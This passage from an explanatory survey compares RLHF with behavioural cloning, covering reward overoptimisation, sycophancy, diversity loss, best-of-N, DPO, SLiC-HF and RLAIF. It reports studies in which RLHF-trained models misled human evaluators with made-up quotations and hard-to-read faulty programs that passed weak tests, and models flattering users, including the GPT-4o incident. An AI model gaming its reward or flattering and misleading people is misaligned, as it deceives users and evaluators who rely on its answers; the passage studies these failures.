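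Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested why fine-tuning on unknown facts causes hallucinations. If cloning teaches a general habit of guessing, any unknown fact should do similar harm. They trained models on made-up facts, some about places with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others about random strings of characters. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. For example, a model that had learned that Bergadena was in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The main cause was therefore interference between similar names, and a habit of guessing explained little of the forgetting.

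They also found a remedy that needs no reward. They briefly trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts while penalising divergence from the copy's predictions. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The KL penalty in RLHF is similar, so it may also protect some knowledge, whatever the reward is.

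Neither experiment shows when a model should decline to answer. Goldberg argued that this required reinforcement learning because nobody knows what a model has learned, but repeated questioning gives a fair estimate. *KARL* (2026) describes a supervised method, R-Tuning, which uses such an estimate to relabel uncertain questions with "I don't know". But each model has different gaps, so developers have to repeat the questioning and relabelling for each one.

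Reinforcement learning avoids the relabelling, but it helps only if a wrong answer earns a lower reward than no answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the threshold in the formula above is zero, and the model should always guess. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to decline questions they can't answer, argues that right-or-wrong rewards like this encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with researchers including OpenAI's Adam Kalai, Vempala makes the same criticism of training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. A three-level reward like the one Goldberg suggested had already worked on a small scale before InstructGPT. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2019 question-answering system whose reward explicitly favoured abstaining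 over a wrong answer, which made its answers more precise and reduced hallucinations.

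## What optimising a learned reward gives up, 2022 to 2026

Developers could in principle correct a reward that encourages guessing. RLHF has other drawbacks that are harder to avoid. Researchers can measure them by comparison with a cloned policy, which has no reward to exploit.

### A reward model in place of people

OpenAI's 2020 summaries got worse once a policy had raised the reward model's score too far, but measuring the decline required new human judgements at every point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by treating the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimised a cloned policy against each small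 reward model and tracked how the policy's answers scored on the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the clone it started from, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. A large a means fast improvement at first, and a large b means the improvement soon turns into a loss.

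With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero, meaning no gain over the clone, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The divergence grows very slowly with N, because it is only log N − (N − 1)/N. If the score peaked at N = 148, where the divergence is about 4, the gain would disappear only when choosing among about 24 million answers. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. By the formula, a run that peaked after 1,000 updates would be no better than the clone after about 2,700, and worse after that.

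Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

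In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty used in InstructGPT gave about the same benefit as stopping training earlier. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random noise in the reward model explains part of the gap between its score and the gold score. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, choosing the highest-scoring answers selects for both equally, and only half of the apparent gain is real. But this kind of noise can't make true quality fall. True quality falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about unfamiliar answers, as it can be about length. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one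 would have been better.

New comparisons of the policy's current answers should correct some of these systematic errors. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. This result supports Anthropic's practice of retraining about once a week, although Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

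The clone is at d = 0 on all of these curves, and a policy optimised far enough against a weak reward model can end up worse than the clone.

### How far a given number of comparisons goes

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall itself.

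Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. In the simplest version of the argument, a policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M answers. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the clone cannot improve quality and may reduce it.

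Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. The evidence that peak quality grows very slowly with more comparisons is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Under the formula, 500 times as many comparisons would raise peak quality by only about 40 per cent. These tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the formula has yet to be tested on a policy trained with PPO.

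### Wrong answers that convince people

Because these experiments treated a gold model as the truth, they could not measure the difference between what raters approve of and what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured that difference with human evaluators on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues first trained 7-billion-parameter models by behavioural cloning on human arguments and correct programs, then trained them further with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the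 other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people recruited online then had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They could earn more by judging correctly. The last column of the table covers questions that both the clone and the PPO model got wrong.

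| Reward used in PPO | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, clone to PPO | Wrong answers accepted, clone to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

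Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the case, and the students spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs than on the clone's, so carelessness does not explain the rise. The problem was in the reward rather than in PPO itself, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less.

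The clone invented evidence too, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The PPO model's arguments were more consistent. In an argument about the economics of academic publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures, and an evaluator gave those figures as a reason for agreeing. The PPO model's faulty programs were harder to read than the clone's and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The clone's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but the students could easily find its mistake.

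The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF than the reading results. The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate evaluators' habits, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to pass simple tests. The reading results have a weakness too, because evaluators had only three minutes for a long passage and had to depend on the model's argument, but many real users check no more carefully than that.

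A cloned model can also mislead people, and evaluators accepted more than 40 per cent of its wrong answers to reading questions. It copies its demonstrators' errors, including persuasive ones. But a reward learned from readers' approval gives a higher score to errors that those readers miss, while the cloning loss does not favour such errors.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's apparent belief, even when it is false. People approve of a wrong answer more easily if it confirms what they already believe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for a cause in Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies. The researchers described each pair of replies by 23 features and used them to predict which reply people chose. The predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference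 model. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose the reply that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy to work out how such a preference affects training. Suppose a clone agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. With a KL multiplier of 0.5, the optimal policy agrees 65 per cent of the time. If the reward model instead scores correction 1 point higher, agreement falls to 3 per cent. If the clone never agrees with the mistake, neither does the optimal policy.

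Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Choosing the best reply from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Across all the prompts, a PPO model was more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT model.

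Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies, just large enough to bring agreement back to the clone's rate. In the example above, the penalty would be 1 point. They proved that this correction changes the policy as little as possible, but did not test it in training. The correction would need a program that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and a policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

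They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of feedback. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI attributed the problem to training that gave too much weight to immediate thumbs-up signals.

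The incident fits the theory but is not a controlled test of it. OpenAI's updates also include supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025), and the public accounts do not separate its effects from those of reinforcement learning.

Cloning and pretraining can produce sycophancy too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model tended to move its answer towards a claim in the prompt. The base models mostly did not abandon a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training showed this behaviour, including those at the SFT stage. Base models have had little training in conversation, which may partly explain the difference, but the behaviour did not require reinforcement learning.

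*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared the training data directly. The researchers found a direction in each network's internal activity that corresponded to sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training examples pointed that way. Demonstrations and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example, except for the Olmo 3 models, where preference data scored higher. This is good evidence that demonstrations contribute to sycophancy. It does not show that the two training stages have equal effects, because a cloned model reproduces roughly the proportion of agreement in its data, while optimising a reward can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one.

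Raters may also have better reasons for liking agreement than the earlier work suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. In three sets of comparisons, the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred when agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on such data would need to learn when the user is right, which is much harder than learning that people like agreement.

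### Variety and generalisation on TL;DR

A policy can also lose variety while its answers improve. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using OpenAI's 2020 data. They compared summaries from the SFT model, the best of 16 summaries from that model, and summaries from a PPO policy. They used GPT-4 to judge each against human summaries.

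Best-of-16 did best, followed by PPO and then SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles that none of the models had trained on. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model transferred well, agreeing with people on 75.8 per cent of Reddit comparisons and 71.6 per cent of news comparisons. The drop for best-of-16 therefore probably came from the SFT model that wrote the candidates.

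The ranking on news depends heavily on using GPT-4 as the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the human references 24 per cent of the time and the SFT model's only 8 per cent of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summaries to the references 30 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that people would also rate PPO above SFT.

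Kirk and colleagues tested existing models on general instructions, and PPO did better than both best-of-16 and SFT. On moderately unfamiliar instructions, all three lost about the same amount of quality. On instructions with several connected steps, which differed more from the training data, PPO held up much better than SFT. Cloning may therefore be weakest when users ask for things the demonstrations did not cover.

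To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct words and phrases, compared the summaries' meanings using a separate network, and checked how often the summaries contradicted one another. PPO summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT summaries, but not in how often they contradicted one another. PPO summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than SFT ones. Best-of-16 showed no loss of variety across posts, so using a reward model does not by itself explain PPO's loss there.

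When Kirk and colleagues raised the multiplier on the KL penalty from 0.05 to as much as 1, summaries of the same post became less varied and quality fell. A larger penalty should have preserved variety by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model. A large enough penalty makes the SFT model itself the optimal policy, so this result must reflect how PPO behaved in practice rather than the objective it was meant to optimise.

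### The two directions of KL divergence

The usual explanation for the loss of variety is that cloning and RLHF measure distance from their targets in opposite directions. KL divergence is not symmetrical. For a target distribution p and a model π, the two versions are

forward: the sum over outputs y of p(y) log(p(y) / π(y))

reverse: the sum over outputs y of π(y) log(π(y) / p(y))

The forward KL divergence averages over the target's outputs, and the reverse version averages over the model's. Cloning minimises the forward divergence from the demonstrators, because the average of −log π over their outputs equals that divergence plus a constant. RLHF minimises the reverse divergence from the optimal policy, because the KL-penalised reward equals a constant minus β times that divergence. Lambert, who also uses this distinction to discuss forgetting, calls the reverse version "mode seeking",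 meaning that the model can concentrate on one likely kind of output and ignore others.

Suppose 60 per cent of people would end the flatmate summary by asking whether to request a share of the bills, and 40 per cent by asking whether to move out. A perfect clone would write the two endings in those proportions. If a model gave the second ending a probability of only 1 per cent, the forward divergence would be about 1.18, and it would grow without limit as that probability approached zero. The reverse divergence would be about 0.46, and would rise only to 0.51 if the model dropped the second ending altogether. Cloning, which minimises the forward divergence, therefore penalises a missing answer much more heavily than minimising the reverse divergence would.

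RLHF also changes the target. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose the first of the two endings. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a score log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than the second's. The table shows how often the optimal policy writes the first ending, starting from a clone that writes it 60 per cent of the time. The last column gives the results when a penalty based on the forward divergence from the clone replaces the usual KL penalty.

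| KL multiplier β | Usual (reverse) penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 91.5% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.99% | 98.1% |

If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two endings, a policy trained with InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02 will almost never write the other. The reward scores the first ending as better, even though people disagreed.

The direction of the divergence matters less than the usual account suggests. As *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) explains, the two directions lead to different results when the model is too limited to match its target. A language model can easily represent a 60–40 or 99–1 split, so with enough training it should reach its target under either direction. The concentration in the table comes mainly from the difference in reward and the small penalty.

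*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even with a forward KL penalty, one strategy takes nearly all the probability once its advantage in reward is large enough compared with β. The forward penalty does slow this down considerably, as the last column shows.

### A taste for familiar text

If the two endings had exactly the same score, the optimal policy would keep the clone's 60–40 split, however large or small the penalty. But raters may score equally good answers differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues, who call it typicality bias: annotators favour text that is more probable under the base model, even when the answers are equally correct. More data would not remove this bias, because even a perfect reward model would reproduce people's preferences.

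The formula for the optimal policy shows how this could reduce variety. Suppose the reward is true quality plus a bonus of c × log ρ(y), where ρ is the starting model. The optimal policy is then proportional to

ρ(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(quality/β)

With c = 0.1, people choosing between two equally good answers would pick one that is ten times as probable as the other only about 56 per cent of the time. Even with this very mild preference, when β = 0.02 the exponent on ρ is 6, and the share of the more common ending rises from 60 to 92 per cent, although neither ending is better. In this account, the raters' preference for probable answers reduces variety, and reinforcement learning magnifies the effect.

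### When cloning reduces variety

Cloning preserves the variety in its demonstrations, which may be much less than the variety the base model could produce. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through training. For the "Think" version, SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the Think SFT model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

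| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Most of the loss of variety came from SFT in both versions, and it was larger with only two teachers. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 per cent of their variety. However, this reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could check and no KL penalty, so the result is only weak evidence about PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The Instruct version's starting point also makes it hard to isolate the effect of its own demonstrations.

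Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a base model's answers differ partly by being wrong in different ways. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, only 38 per cent of the loss remained on a test of simple programs, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, both trained versions beat the base model in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, although the variety of their stories had fallen by about 63 per cent.

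Other studies attribute the loss of variety to different causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions each produced answers with only one meaning. The paper also cites researchers who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's outputs can even be more varied than the text it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data. These findings are compatible if SFT moves the variety of a model's outputs towards that of its demonstrations, whether that is an increase or a decrease.

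It is also unclear how much of the variety is permanently lost. Karouzos and colleagues found that preventing the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not restore it, and concluded that changing how a trained model is used is not enough. They did not test verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a way round typicality bias. In this method, a user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the less typical jokes are good, then training only made such jokes rare, and the model can still write them.

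## Using preferences without reinforcement learning, since 2022

Reinforcement learning is the most complicated part of the three-stage pipeline, but comparisons can improve a model without it. Developers can use the reward model to choose among a supervised model's outputs, or they can train the model on the preferences with a supervised loss.

### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N generates N outputs and returns the one the reward model scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged. It did better than reinforcement learning in WebGPT and in Kirk and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts.

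Selection still moves the outputs away from what the model would normally write, and KL divergence can measure how far. Suppose u is the share of the model's possible outputs, weighted by probability, that score below a given one. For a single draw, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of N draws falls below some value t only if all N draws do, which has probability tᴺ. High values of u therefore become more common, by a factor of N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the divergence, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows with a short integral:

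KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64 this is about 3.2, and doubling N to 128 raises it only to about 3.9.

Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. For summaries the formula is usually close, because a model rarely writes the same one twice. If no summary has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is at most 0.008.

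Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of N outputs, as scored by the reward model, can beat a single output from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This is because, if N + 1 outputs are drawn and one is set aside as the single output, it has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best. For N = 64 the limit is 98.5 per cent, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single ones only 68 per cent of the time. Some of that difference comes from disagreement between people, and the rest from the reward model's errors.

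The main drawback is the computation needed for each use. A best-of-64 summariser writes 64 summaries of every post, so after about 15,600 posts it has written a million, as many as OpenAI's policy wrote in a whole reinforcement learning run in 2020. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, consider the method impractical even when N, the number of samples, is moderate.

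### Cloning the best outputs

Developers can do this extra computation just once by fine-tuning the model on the selected outputs, a method known as filtered cloning. A perfect clone of a best-of-64 system would write equally good summaries in a single attempt.

OpenAI used filtered cloning in products that many people took for examples of RLHF. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT models the default in its API. A side note in the announcement mentioned a "similar but slightly different" training method from the one in the InstructGPT paper, according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post. Later that year OpenAI published an index of its models, which explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7, and had used PPO only for the later text-davinci-003. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest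 GPT-3 Model?* also reports this distinction. The LessWrong post's author had spent months telling people that RLHF caused text-davinci-002's odd behaviour.

Comparing the two models does not isolate what PPO adds. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If any of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the resulting behaviour by imitating their outputs.

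Later developers often used a reward model to do the filtering. RAFT, a 2023 method mentioned in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), fine-tunes a model on the outputs its reward model scores highest. Google DeepMind's ReST, also from 2023, repeats the cycle, using each improved model to generate the next set of candidates. Meta similarly fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs.

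Filtered cloning achieved only part of the possible improvement on Reddit summaries. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) started with a 770-million-parameter model already trained on Reddit users' summaries. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on OpenAI's 2020 comparisons to pick the better of two summaries. The ranking model ranked the starting model's summaries above the Reddit users' own 45 per cent of the time. Cloning the summaries that people had preferred in the 2020 comparisons raised this to 52 per cent. Cloning instead the best of eight summaries from the model itself, as picked by the ranking model, raised it to 65 per cent, although the same ranking model had therefore both chosen the training summaries and evaluated the result.

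The first of these gains was probably small because the preferred summary in a pair can still be mediocre. Rafailov and colleagues also found that cloning preferred summaries brought no significant improvement.

### Using the rejected outputs

Filtering also discards the model's bad outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, kept them by changing each instruction to fit the output. For example, a reward model might rank an answer above 75 per cent of the training data. The language model would then train on that answer paired with an instruction to write one of that rank, and users could later ask for a higher rank.

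The experiments used a simpler version, in which a program checked answers to 12 kinds of reasoning problem and the new instruction reflected whether the answer was right. The method did 11.2 per cent better than PPO on average and 32.6 per cent better than cloning only the correct answers. Filtered cloning therefore did worse than PPO here as well, though these problems had right answers and the experiments used no human preferences.

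Zhao and colleagues used the rejected output directly. For a preferred summary y_w and a rejected summary y_l of a post x, their method, SLiC-HF, minimises

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first part of the loss is zero once the preferred summary is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. With δ = 1, as in the experiments, it must be about 2.7 times as probable. The second part is an ordinary cloning loss on a reference summary y_ref, multiplied by λ. It keeps the model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, but doesn't require a second copy of the model.

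When the researchers trained directly on OpenAI's comparisons, the summaries kept getting longer, and the researchers had to pick a version from partway through training. Training was more stable when the supervised model wrote eight new summaries of each post and the ranking model sorted them into pairs. The ranking model rated this version's summaries above the Reddit users' summaries 86 per cent of the time.

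Crowd workers confirmed that SLiC-HF was better than filtered cloning. They saw four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's 73 per cent of the time, the Reddit user's 13 per cent, and the supervised model's and the filtered clone's 5 per cent each. Average quality ratings were 3.10 for the supervised model, 3.32 for the filtered clone and 3.82 for SLiC-HF, so filtered cloning achieved less than a third of SLiC-HF's improvement over the supervised model. SLiC-HF's summaries were the longest, but it still did better when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

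### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same month, also trains on pairs with a supervised loss. They derived that loss from the RLHF objective in three steps.

1. Take the formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty and rearrange it to give the reward, where π\* is the optimal policy and ρ is the starting model:

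   r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

2. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both summaries are of the same post, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

   P = σ(β log(π\*(y_w | x)/ρ(y_w | x)) − β log(π\*(y_l | x)/ρ(y_l | x)))

3. Replace the unknown optimal policy π\* with the policy π being trained, and minimise the negative logarithm of the predicted probability:

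   loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/ρ(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/ρ(y_l | x)))

The method is practical because Z(x) cancels in the second step. Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than 10²²⁵ sequences of 48 tokens, too many to add up. The remaining loss uses only probabilities that the two models can calculate for existing summaries.

The quantity β log(π/ρ) therefore acts as a reward, and training the policy also trains an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can express any reward, up to a term that depends only on the input and so affects neither people's choices between outputs nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the starting model gives every output a nonzero probability.

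### One comparison in numbers

In the flatmate example, most readers preferred summary B, which mentions the money, to summary A. Suppose the starting model gives B a log-probability of −60 and A −55, so A is about 148 times as probable. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for Reddit summaries.

Before training, π and ρ are identical, so both rewards are zero. The predicted probability that someone prefers B is 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of B and halves that of A, their rewards become 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.35. The difference is 0.69, which raises the predicted probability that someone prefers B to 67 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.41.

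Summary A is still 37 times as probable as B, because DPO measures each probability against the starting model. If 73 per cent of people prefer B, the average loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 1, at which point A is still 20 times as probable as B. With β = 0.1, B would be 148 times as probable as A. β therefore has the same role here as in reinforcement learning.

### How DPO differs from cloning

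DPO resembles behavioural cloning in practice because the data are fixed before training, the model generates no text during training, and each update changes the probabilities of texts in the dataset. Unlike a cloning update, a DPO update also lowers the log-probability of the rejected output relative to the preferred one.

The updates also shrink as the model learns. Cloning gives every demonstration the same weight, but DPO multiplies each update by β(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the person's choice. In the example, this weight falls from 0.25 to 0.17. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

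The loss depends only on the relative change between the two summaries' probabilities, so unlike the cloning loss, it can fall while both become less likely. Halving B's probability and cutting A's to an eighth would give the same loss of 0.41 as doubling B's and halving A's. The loss does not control which other outputs would become more likely instead.

### Results on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, on OpenAI's 2020 comparisons. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the Reddit users' own about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's about 57 per cent. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36 and 26 per cent. DPO also did slightly better than best-of-N on the Reddit posts.

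In a direct comparison that collected 272 responses, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. GPT-4, judging the same comparison, chose DPO's summaries 54 per cent of the time when it was instructed to look for a concise summary, but only 47 per cent when it was not.

The PPO model in this test may have been weak. People preferred its summaries to the supervised model's only 57 per cent of the time, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments they preferred those of a model trained by reinforcement learning 73 per cent of the time. The models and judges differed, so this comparison is rough. In a separate test on film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO must have fallen well short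 of the best possible policy.

Zhao and colleagues avoided the risk of tuning PPO badly by comparing SLiC-HF's summaries with those that OpenAI's own 6-billion-parameter PPO model wrote in 2020. The table includes results from this test and from Lee and colleagues, all based on human judgments.

| Summaries tested | Compared with | People preferred the tested summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | PPO, Rafailov and colleagues' run | 58% |
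| SLiC-HF, pairs sorted by a ranking model | OpenAI's 2020 PPO model | 66% |
| SLiC-HF, pairs sorted by a reward model | OpenAI's 2020 PPO model | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning on human comparisons | Supervised model | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on a model's comparisons | Supervised model | 71% |

The 56 per cent result could be due to chance. The 66 per cent result is statistically significant, but SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, averaging 37 words to the PPO model's 33, and the two models did about equally well at similar lengths. A model roughly an eighth of the size therefore matched the 2020 result without reinforcement learning, though it used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which is larger than any network in the PPO run.

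### A model in place of the human judges

Lee and colleagues, whose work appears in the last row of the table, tested a different simplification. They kept the reward model and reinforcement learning but replaced the human judges with PaLM 2, a Google language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They also replaced PPO with a version of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

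The researchers gave PaLM 2 a post and two summaries, and it generated an explanation of the summaries' merits and then probabilities for the answers "1" and "2". Language models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeated the question with the summaries swapped and averaged the results. They trained the reward model on these probabilities, which show which summary was favoured and by how much.

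In a direct comparison, people preferred summaries from the model trained on machine judgements to those from the model trained on human judgements half the time. Both models wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but still outperformed it after an adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human choices 78 per cent of the time. This is not directly comparable with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people in OpenAI's 2020 study, because Lee and colleagues tested only comparisons where the human judge had been confident, which are easier. A much smaller version of PaLM 2 agreed only 62.7 per cent of the time, yet a policy trained on its judgements still beat the supervised model 68 per cent of the time. When the small model instead scored each summary from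 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model, the resulting policy beat the supervised model 74 per cent of the time.

On this task, then, a language model could replace the human judges, but the policy still needed comparisons indicating which of its summaries were better.

### The case for PPO

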